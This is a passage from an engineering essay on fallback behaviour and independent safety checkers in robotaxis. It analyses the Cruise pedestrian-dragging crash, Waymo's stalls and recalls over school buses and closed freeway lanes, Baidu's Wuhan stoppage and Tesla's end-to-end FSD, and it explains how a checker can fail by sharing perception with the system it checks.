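The robotaxi accelerated while the woman was in its lane because a learned model predicted that she would be clear in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

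According to Exponent's summary, the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation, which puts the last moment to start braking at 0.78 seconds before impact, 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. A car that slowed down when it detected the first collision would have had time to stop, but one that waited until she was in its lane would have had to brake instantly.

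### Why the robotaxi pulled over

Cruise's collision detection system chose the stopping manoeuvre after estimating the severity of a crash from the type of object and the place of impact. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop in place, but a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

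The system worked out the place of impact from tracking data recorded just before the collision. By then, the lidars that supplied this data detected little of the woman except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. The software had stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because after a crash it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

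A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it did not need to move even after a side impact. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. If the map had been right, or the software had correctly identified where the impact occurred, the car would probably have stayed still.

The collision checker had predicted the first impact but allowed the second movement. The reason can only be inferred, because Cruise blacked out most of the planning details in the public version of Exponent's analysis. The checker probably compared the planned path with the objects that the software was tracking, and after the impact the software wasn't tracking the woman. It briefly detected her legs but didn't classify them, although they stayed in view of a side camera throughout. If this explanation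 is right, it was a common-cause failure, because losing track of the woman led to the wrong manoeuvre and also left the checker with no obstacle to compare with the path.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and after four seconds the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car and stopped it. According to Koopman, the robotaxi might otherwise have dragged her as far as 30 metres. The wheel sensors couldn't detect a pedestrian, but they didn't depend on the tracking data that had failed.

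### Evidence for the fallback itself

A fallback often takes over when the car's perception is least reliable. The Simplex proof assumes an accurate estimate of the system's state when the baseline controller takes control. In the Cruise crash, the software had the wrong position for the woman, so even a perfectly executed pull-over was dangerous. A fallback that moves the car after a crash needs an independent way to confirm that nobody is underneath or beside the wheels, preferably using sensors that the first impact hasn't disrupted.

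The fallback manoeuvre also needs its own safety argument, because ordinary driving provides almost no evidence about it. The 2023 collision was the first time a Cruise robotaxi had been involved in injuring a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Those miles were evidence of how often the cars crashed, but not of what a car would do after running over someone. To learn that, engineers would have to stage collisions with dummies in front of, beside and under the car, and test its response to each.

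Koopman proposes keeping the car still until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, with a brief wait for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet. If the car had waited a few seconds, the staff would have had a chance to keep it still. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

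Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency vehicles, which gave the company a reason to get its cars moving quickly. Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have influenced the design.

### The recall and the suspension

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again after the crash. According to the law firm's report, Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for officials the day after the crash, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The law firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, but it faulted Cruise for continuing to give the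 media and the public incomplete facts.

In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would have kept the car stationary in this crash. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. California's utilities regulator opened a separate case over the missing information, and Cruise offered to settle it for $75,000.

### When remote staff can't keep up

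Staying put was the right response for a car with a person underneath, but a stationary car can be dangerous too. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but as requests piled up, some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

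Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Requests for confirmation rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5.55 p.m.

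By then the stalled cars were holding up emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car had blocked its route. Other cars obstructed fire crews, including at the substation fire. City dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo blamed the surge in requests for delays on that line as well. The company declined to tell a city hearing how many remote staff it had for each car.

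A remote team that is large enough on a normal day can fall behind very quickly. In an invented example, suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, who take 30 seconds to answer each request. If each car needs help once every two hours, the workers are busy about a third of the time and usually answer at once. If a power cut then makes every car need help after every ten minutes of driving, the team can still answer only 20 requests a minute. Each car gets a turn once every 40 minutes, so it drives for ten minutes and waits for nearly thirty. At any moment, about 590 cars are stopped in the road waiting for help. Doubling the team would still leave about 380 waiting.

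Waiting for human help might have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash, but it stalled Waymo's cars during a power cut. The results differ partly because of how often each situation arises and partly because of how many cars face it at once. If cars must wait for help after hitting someone, two will rarely be waiting at the same time, whereas a power cut affects hundreds.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These measures address power cuts, but other conditions can also stop many cars. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again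 after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Wuhan: a hundred cars stop at once

A larger simultaneous stoppage happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road, according to a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Some stopped on elevated roads, where passengers could open the doors but had nowhere safe to go. Gioino (2026) reports waits of up to two hours. Other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars from behind, though police reported no injuries.

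Police blamed a "system failure". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication failure the most likely cause. He argues in Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. By September, service had resumed in some outer districts, but Baidu still hadn't published the specific cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

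Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, whereas Baidu's cars should have moved out of the traffic, so a fallback has to be able to distinguish between such situations. It also has to work without a connection, because losing the connection may be what triggered it. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the car to choose and carry out a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

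### A safety case for the whole fleet

The risk from a stopped car depends on how many others have stopped. If 800 cars were each stopped 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, on average about eight would be stopped at any time. More than 20 would be stopped only about 0.01 per cent of the time, and other traffic could easily drive around them. But a lost cloud connection or a power cut can stop a large share of the fleet together, blocking the detours as well as the main roads. A safety case based on one car at a time would omit this risk, even if its estimate for each car were correct.

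Stopped cars can also trap one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut. Staff may need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately. San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with the city.

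### Safe states outside driving

An AI system outside driving has a safe state if it can stop without leaving a situation that gets worse by itself, and if the people relying on it can wait or take over. A chatbot usually meets both conditions, as does a program that edits a spare copy of some files. A trading system does not if it has bought shares but not yet made the second trade meant to limit the risk, because prices keep moving after it stops. A chemical plant can often shut down safely, but only because engineers built the means to do it. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing. The number of systems that stop at once also matters. A hospital might manage without one AI scheduling assistant for an afternoon but struggle if it lost every assistant built on the same model. Where no safe state exists, the fallback must be able to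 continue the essential part of the task, and its designers have to show that it can do so without the failed system.

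## Waymo: a checker for every proposed path

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A separate safety system in each car checks every path the driver model proposes. The stalls in San Francisco were failures of Waymo's fallback, while its recalls of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern driving that the checker is supposed to prevent. The cars rarely hit anything, but they drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, often on paths that were physically clear.

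### From sensors to a path

Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* outlines the design. The Waymo Foundation Model, a large learned network, takes in data through two parts that work at different speeds.

The faster part is a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects with their attributes. It also produces embeddings, long lists of numbers that later parts of the network have learned to use but people can't read directly.

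The slower part is a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini so that it could draw on general knowledge when the car meets something rare. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead. Even if the lane beside it is clear, the model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo explains in its August 2026 post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so this one only gives the rest of the system "hints".

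Both parts feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps and generates a trajectory for the car. The full network is too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo uses distillation, in which a large "teacher" network trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its behaviour. The student, which has the same structure as the teacher, is the driver model that runs in the car.

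Waymo trains the foundation model as a whole, as in end-to-end driving, but keeps some intermediate results, such as objects and the layout of the road, in a form that other software can read. A checker can then compare a proposed path with these results. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Tesla takes the opposite view. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

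### What the validation layer checks

Waymo calls its checker an "onboard validation layer". According to the August post, it checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

The two kinds of constraint require very different information. The layer needs distances, speeds and the grip of the road to check whether the car can stop before an obstacle. To check whether the car may pass a bus, it has to identify the vehicle as a school bus, recognize the arm on its side as a stop sign, and determine that the sign applies to traffic in the car's lane. The checkers in the Simplex family and Mobileye's safe-distance formula deal almost entirely with the first kind.

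Waymo's layer is itself "AI-based", perhaps because a checker that enforces traffic law needs some learned perception, either its own or another system's. No short program can recognise a school bus in a camera image. The August post mentions reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Engineers can't verify such a checker as Jackson and colleagues verified their 32 lines of code. The checker can still apply a fixed limit exactly, but it will give a wrong answer if a network supplies it with wrong facts.

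### How separate the layer is

Waymo describes the layer as separate and independent, but its December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the world decoder, which also generates the trajectories. The post also describes the readable list of objects as useful for safety checks while the car is driving.

If the layer relies on those outputs, a single error could make both the decoder and the layer fail. For example, if the encoder misses a pedestrian, the decoder could plan a path through her, and the layer would check that path against a list of objects that doesn't include her. This would be a common-cause failure, which Mobileye's two sensing channels are meant to avoid.

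Shared signals aren't always dangerous, since Waymo's layer could test the decoder's signals against raw sensor readings, as the checker in Certified Control does, or use them alongside its own perception. The two posts don't describe the layer's sensors, the computer it runs on, its training data or what the car does after a rejection. They also give no figures for how often the layer rejects a path or misses a bad one.

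Waymo's earlier safety reports also describe protections in the hardware, including a second computer that can stop the car, backup braking and steering, and a separate collision-avoidance system that checks for objects the main system has missed. The collision-avoidance system could detect the missed pedestrian even if the validation layer shared the encoder's error, but it would not keep the car out of a closed lane with nothing in it.

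Shared training could also weaken the checks that Waymo makes outside the car. The company tests its driver model in a simulator and uses an automated "Critic" to search driving records for bad behaviour. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driver model risks "grading its own homework". But the driver model, simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model couldn't tell a line of cones from harmless clutter, the car might enter a closed lane and the Critic might classify the trip as normal. This is a possible weakness rather than a known fault, and Waymo's own monitoring did find the first of its school-bus violations.

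Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains how the company decides whether its cars are ready. Waymo applies twelve criteria before major software updates and moves to new cities, and a steering committee and a safety board review the remaining risk. The criteria cover the complete automated driving system, and Waymo's account does not include a separate safety argument for the validation layer. An engineer would need such an argument to trust the layer with a different driver model.

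### What the crash record measures

The strongest evidence for Waymo's design is how rarely its cars injure people. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) compares them with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities. Over more than 170 million driverless miles through December 2025, the cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes in each of three categories: those that set off an airbag, those with any injury, and those with a serious injury or worse. In Waymo's later figures, through June 2026, the reduction in serious crashes was about 95 per cent.

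This figure has a wide margin of error because serious crashes are rare. At the human rate, the 271.3 million miles behind it would have produced about 57 such crashes. Waymo's rate, rounded to 0.01 per million miles, implies between two and four. If the number was three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8, which would put the reduction between 85 and 99 per cent, treating the human rate as exact.

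However, the human crash rate isn't exact. Many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, while Waymo has to report its crashes to federal regulators, so comparisons are more reliable for severe crashes. The result also depends on how well the benchmark matches the streets, hours and weather in which Waymo's cars drive. Waymo produces the comparison itself, and it pools miles from many versions of its software, which can hide a fault that appears in only one version.

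None of these figures measures how much the validation layer contributes. Suppose two fleets each have one serious crash per 100 million miles. In the first, the driver model proposes a dangerous path once per million miles, and the checker misses one in 100 of them. In the second, the driver model proposes one every 50 million miles, and the checker misses half. Removing the checker would make crashes 100 times as frequent in the first fleet but only twice as frequent in the second. Good sensors, detailed maps, remote staff and the choice of where to operate also affect the crash rate.

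To measure the layer's contribution, engineers could replay recorded trips in simulation with the layer switched off, much as Terrosi and colleagues did with their monitor. Counting rejections wouldn't be enough because some of the rejected paths would have been safe.

The crash record also leaves out violations that hurt nobody, such as those of 12 Waymo cars cited for passing school buses over a seven-week period. NHTSA (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, they drove about 14 million miles in those seven weeks.

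### Five recalls

The table lists five Waymo recalls from December 2025 to November 2026. The vehicle counts for the first three come from the NHTSA filings, and the count for the last two comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last column is an inference from the published descriptions.

| Date of recall report | Vehicles | What the cars did | Could a rule against collisions have prevented it? |
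|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Only if someone was in the path |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into standing water | Only if the rule treated deep water as an obstacle |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Only if someone or something was in the path |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Only if someone or something was in the path |
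| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for officers' hand signals | Possibly, since one case ended in a collision |

The flood recall is the only one about a purely physical hazard. In April 2026, an empty car came to an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA (2026) said the software might slow the car and then drive it into the water. A checker could prevent this with a limit on water depth, if it could estimate the depth.

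### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In the case that led to the first federal investigation, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Georgia and then drove around the front of it. The car passed near children getting off and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

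Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces such violations to a conflict between two sensible aims: waiting for school buses and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The second aim had caused no trouble around school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

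A rule against collisions would probably have allowed these paths. Waymo reports that its systems for detecting and avoiding people were fully functional as the cars passed, and that no collisions occurred. If a child had been in view and in the path, the car might well have stopped. The law requires drivers to wait because a child may come into view too late for them to stop.

On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished updating the affected cars with software that no longer prioritized clearing the way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the violations continued, and by January the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School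 Buses*, 2026).

One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, four other vehicles drove past the bus. A worker in Michigan then answered "No", and the car also drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account is preliminary and comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

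This could have happened even if the November update had completely fixed the original fault, because the car was cautious until a human gave it false information. If that answer simply replaced the car's own observations, it bypassed the checker. One remedy would be to let remote staff make the car more cautious at any time, but less cautious only if its sensors independently show that the arm has folded away. Some cars would then wait behind buses with broken signals, and a similar rule for dark traffic lights would bring back the queues in San Francisco during a power cut.

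"Better than human" is a weak standard here because five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, one of them just after the Waymo car.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

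It is hard to tell how much the fix helped without the total number of incidents and their dates. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following six months of school, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. But halving the rate would be a poor result for a defect the company had reported as fixed.

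The rule that the cars should follow is also hard to state. In an earlier request for information, NHTSA asked about cars passing a bus while its stop arm was extended, and about cars passing a bus that was preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or just finishing. A checker can test for an extended arm if it recognises the arm reliably. To detect that a bus is preparing to load or unload, it has to predict what the driver is about to do, and an error in that kind of prediction led to the recall.

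### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, and that both could happen together.

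Waymo stopped freeway driving, changed the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The update helped the cars recognise construction zones better, raised the zones' priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Eleven more incidents in closed lanes followed, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Rivers reports that Waymo said none caused a collision or an injury.

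A collision rule would accept a path between two cones if the gap was wide enough and the lane beyond was empty. But someone could enter the lane too late for the car to stop. With a response time of half a second and braking at 7.5 m/s², a car needs about 71 metres to stop from 105 km/h and about 14 metres from 40 km/h. If a worker stepped out from behind a lorry 30 metres ahead, only the slower car could stop in time.

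Recognising the construction zone therefore also affects the collision calculation. On an open freeway, a checker can reasonably assume that nobody is about to walk out from behind a parked vehicle, but it can't assume this in a construction zone. Mobileye's rules for hidden road users can incorporate such an assumption, but the car still has to determine which assumption applies.

The incidents since October are harder to explain than the early school-bus cases because Waymo had by then said publicly that its validation layer checked compliance with traffic law. Either the layer didn't recognise the closures, its rules didn't cover them, or some other consideration outranked them. The July filing supports the first and third explanations for the spring incidents. If the car's perception missed the cones and the layer used the same perception, checking every path would have made no difference.

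In a related case on Interstate 280, California Highway Patrol officers were conducting a traffic break, a moving closure in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The shoulder may have been clear of obstacles, so a rule against collisions could have allowed the manoeuvre, but a rule against overtaking on the shoulder could have rejected it using only the map and lane markings.

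California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the order stays in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other cities too. The company filed the new recall without a finished software fix, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

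### When rules conflict

In the school-bus cases and some of the spring freeway cases, the car broke one rule to follow another. It passed a bus to avoid blocking it, or entered a closed lane to avoid a hazard in an open one. The software updates changed which aim took priority.

Mobileye's rules avoid this problem because they never conflict, but traffic laws sometimes do. A driver must stay out of a closed lane, but must enter it if a police officer says so, and perhaps to avoid hitting a child. Twenty rules make 190 pairs. Some of those pairs never conflict, and a general ordering can settle many of the others, but each exception adds cases for engineers to test. The August 2025 release also shows that an ordering can work for years and then fail because a different part of the software starts to report conflicts that aren't real.

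A checker can reduce this risk by allowing exceptions to some rules only when a separate, well-tested condition applies. The driver model could still infer that it was blocking the school bus, but the checker would reject any path past the bus while its stop arm was out. This works only if the checker doesn't make exceptions based on the driver model's reason for moving.

### An officer hidden from view

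The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the Waymo car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

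The car probably went wrong by treating the instruction as finished when it could no longer see the person who gave it. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. A human driver who has been told to wait keeps waiting even if a lorry passes between them and the officer. To enforce this, a checker must store the last instruction and have a rule for when that instruction ends.

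A rule about physical distance might have helped in this case, because it ended in a collision. If the other vehicle was visible early enough, the checker could have rejected the path into the intersection without knowing anything about the officer. If that vehicle appeared after the car had set off, only following the instruction to wait could have prevented the crash.

The same limit applied in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school. A Waymo car hit the child, who suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Collision rules are meant for events like this, but here too the safe speed depended on context. It was school drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A checker that used only the positions of visible people would have had little basis for slowing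 the car before the child appeared.

### Rules that are easier to check

When Waymo could not make its cars recognise closed lanes reliably, it replaced its rule about closed lanes with a ban on freeway driving. A car can use its map to check whether a route includes a freeway, and engineers can test that check thoroughly. However, the ban also rules out all the freeway trips that would have been safe.

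The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction, that Waymo stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when documented violations justify suspending operations, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. A restriction by time and place needs only a clock and a map, so it would have kept even cars that could not recognise a stop arm away from most school buses near schools.

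Developers of goal-setting AI can make the same substitution. If a checker can't distinguish legitimate payments from fraudulent ones, it can still block every payment to a new account until a person approves it. But this also delays legitimate payments, and the Austin dispute shows that the company running the system may not be willing to accept that inconvenience.

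## Tesla and Nvidia: end-to-end driving and the case for a second stack

Waymo checks every path that its driver model proposes. Tesla has not described a comparable checker for Full Self-Driving (FSD), which uses a single neural network to turn camera images into steering and acceleration. Nvidia, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, also relies on an end-to-end network, but runs a second, conventional stack (a complete set of driving software) alongside it. Nvidia's design debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

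For private owners, both products are Level 2 systems, so the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, which it offered in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June 2026.

### The argument for one network

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argued for a single network in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) and in two talks in February and June 2026, both called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. Tesla used to have separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, which were easier to debug. Elluswamy says the company gave them up mainly because nobody could write down what people want from a driver. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the right choice depends on the speed, the situation and the passenger.

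His best example is a large puddle on a two-way road, which the car can avoid only by using the oncoming lane. Suppose a planner adds up penalty points, with 100 for entering the oncoming lane and 5 for driving through a puddle. It will always drive through the puddle, even if the road ahead is visibly empty. Cutting the lane penalty to 3 would make the car always pull out, even just before a blind bend. The penalty therefore has to depend on visibility, oncoming traffic, the depth of the water and many other factors. Ten yes-or-no factors would give 1,024 combinations. A person can usually decide at a glance, so Tesla trains its network on how people drive.

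The second part of the argument is that information can get lost between modules. Perception has to summarise the scene for the planner, and the summary may leave out what matters. In one of Elluswamy's videos, a Tesla waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road. In another, it backs away from some geese that are standing still and drives around them. The birds' leg movements hint at what they will do, but few programmers would think to include those in a list of objects. Uncertainty is also hard to pass on. If perception is 60 per cent sure that an obstacle exists, the list can include it or omit it, or the planner can handle a probability for every item. Elluswamy said in June that the last option is technically possible but doesn't work well in practice.

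When a single network gives a poor steering command, training calculates how each weight contributed and adjusts all of them, including those that process the raw images. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the gradients, which carry these corrections, flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". End-to-end training therefore penalises a perception error according to how much it worsens the driving, whereas a team that trains perception separately might penalise a 30-centimetre error equally for a distant parked van and a cyclist beside the bumper.

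Elluswamy's most impressive evidence is a video of a car losing control on a motorway. The Tesla behind it brakes at about 4 m/s² while the other car is still moving out of the Tesla's lane, before that car hits the barrier and bounces back. A planner that looked only for overlapping paths might have braked later. One video can't show how often the network reacts this well. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) concludes that end-to-end learning is becoming a dominant commercial strategy and copes with rare situations, though it describes the evidence from the road as early.

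### Why a checker is still possible

The puddle example is a strong argument against dividing up the driver model, but a weaker one against a checker. A checker only has to establish that the oncoming lane will stay clear for long enough, not whether the puddle is worth avoiding. If the car needs four seconds in that lane at 30 km/h, and an oncoming car might be doing 50 km/h, the two cars together cover about 89 metres in that time. The checker can accept the manoeuvre if it confirms that much empty road and reject it otherwise.

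End-to-end training also leaves one boundary in place, between the network's output and the brakes and steering. Tesla's network issues a steering and acceleration command 36 times a second. A checker at that boundary could work like the switching logic in Simplex.

However, the checker would need its own information about obstacles. Elluswamy's objection to interfaces has some merit here, because a checker with a crude summary of the scene would reject many good commands. Rules that depend on context, such as Waymo's rules for school buses, are also as hard to write for a checker as for a planner.

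Tesla still has to write down some values. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common training process in which the network first learns to imitate good human drivers. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward results such as larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions by the driver. Somebody has to choose those rewards, which they list as one of the difficulties. When a listener asked in February whether Tesla's simulator penalises collisions, Elluswamy said that it does and that Tesla can use explicit collision checks to do so. Tesla can therefore state at least one rule precisely enough for training. Enforcing it on the road is harder, because a car has to detect the obstacle first.

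### Separate protections in a Tesla

Each Tesla has two driving chips with separate power supplies, sensor connections and communication links. Elluswamy said in June that each chip has a copy of the networks, that the two cross-check each other, and that either can drive the car if the other fails. This protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the network, because two copies that receive the same misleading picture will probably make the same mistake.

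When both chips work, Tesla uses them together for what Elluswamy called higher levels of intelligence. The car may therefore drive less well after one fails, so Tesla would need separate evidence of how well it drives on a single chip.

Tesla's cars also have active safety functions, including AEB. Elluswamy compares FSD with manual driving while those functions are on. He doesn't explain whether AEB stays active as a separate function when FSD is driving, or which takes priority if they conflict. Even a fully separate AEB function would depend on the same cameras as FSD in a car with no other forward sensors.

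FSD's network can also output the objects, lanes and traffic lights it has detected, or a explanation of a decision in words. Elluswamy says these outputs help provide safety guarantees. They can help engineers trace a mistake, but they come from the same network that made it. Tesla tests new versions of that network in a simulator, a second network that generates video for all eight cameras. Engineers can use the simulator to replay an old error or make another car cut in. Elluswamy argued in February that the two networks can be verified independently because Tesla trains them differently, but in June he said the same data can train both. A hazard that Tesla's cameras rarely record could therefore be missing from both the driving network's training and its tests.

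It is unclear whether any code outside the network can veto a command, what happens when the two chips produce different outputs, and what a driverless Tesla taxi does when its cameras can't see.

### Cameras that didn't detect their own poor vision

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software that detects when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and warns the driver. This software is a limited checker because it evaluates the driver model's input instead of its output, and its fallback is the human driver.

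On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD software to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents for analysis. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

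A warning that late is almost useless. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and its driver takes two seconds to look up and start braking. The car covers 56 metres in that time and another 51 while braking at 7.5 m/s², so the warning has to come at least 3.9 seconds before the car would reach the other vehicle.

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. One possible reason, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office, is that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla.

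NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, names two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency asks for their training data and classification thresholds, so both are probably learned. If so, Tesla checks one learned component with another that uses the same cameras.

In the request, NHTSA also asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, whether this made the system miss more real hazards, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla hasn't made its reasons for the update public. If it wanted to annoy drivers less, its motive would resemble the one that led Uber to delay emergency braking. On the same day, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little evidence of a hazard, according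 to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

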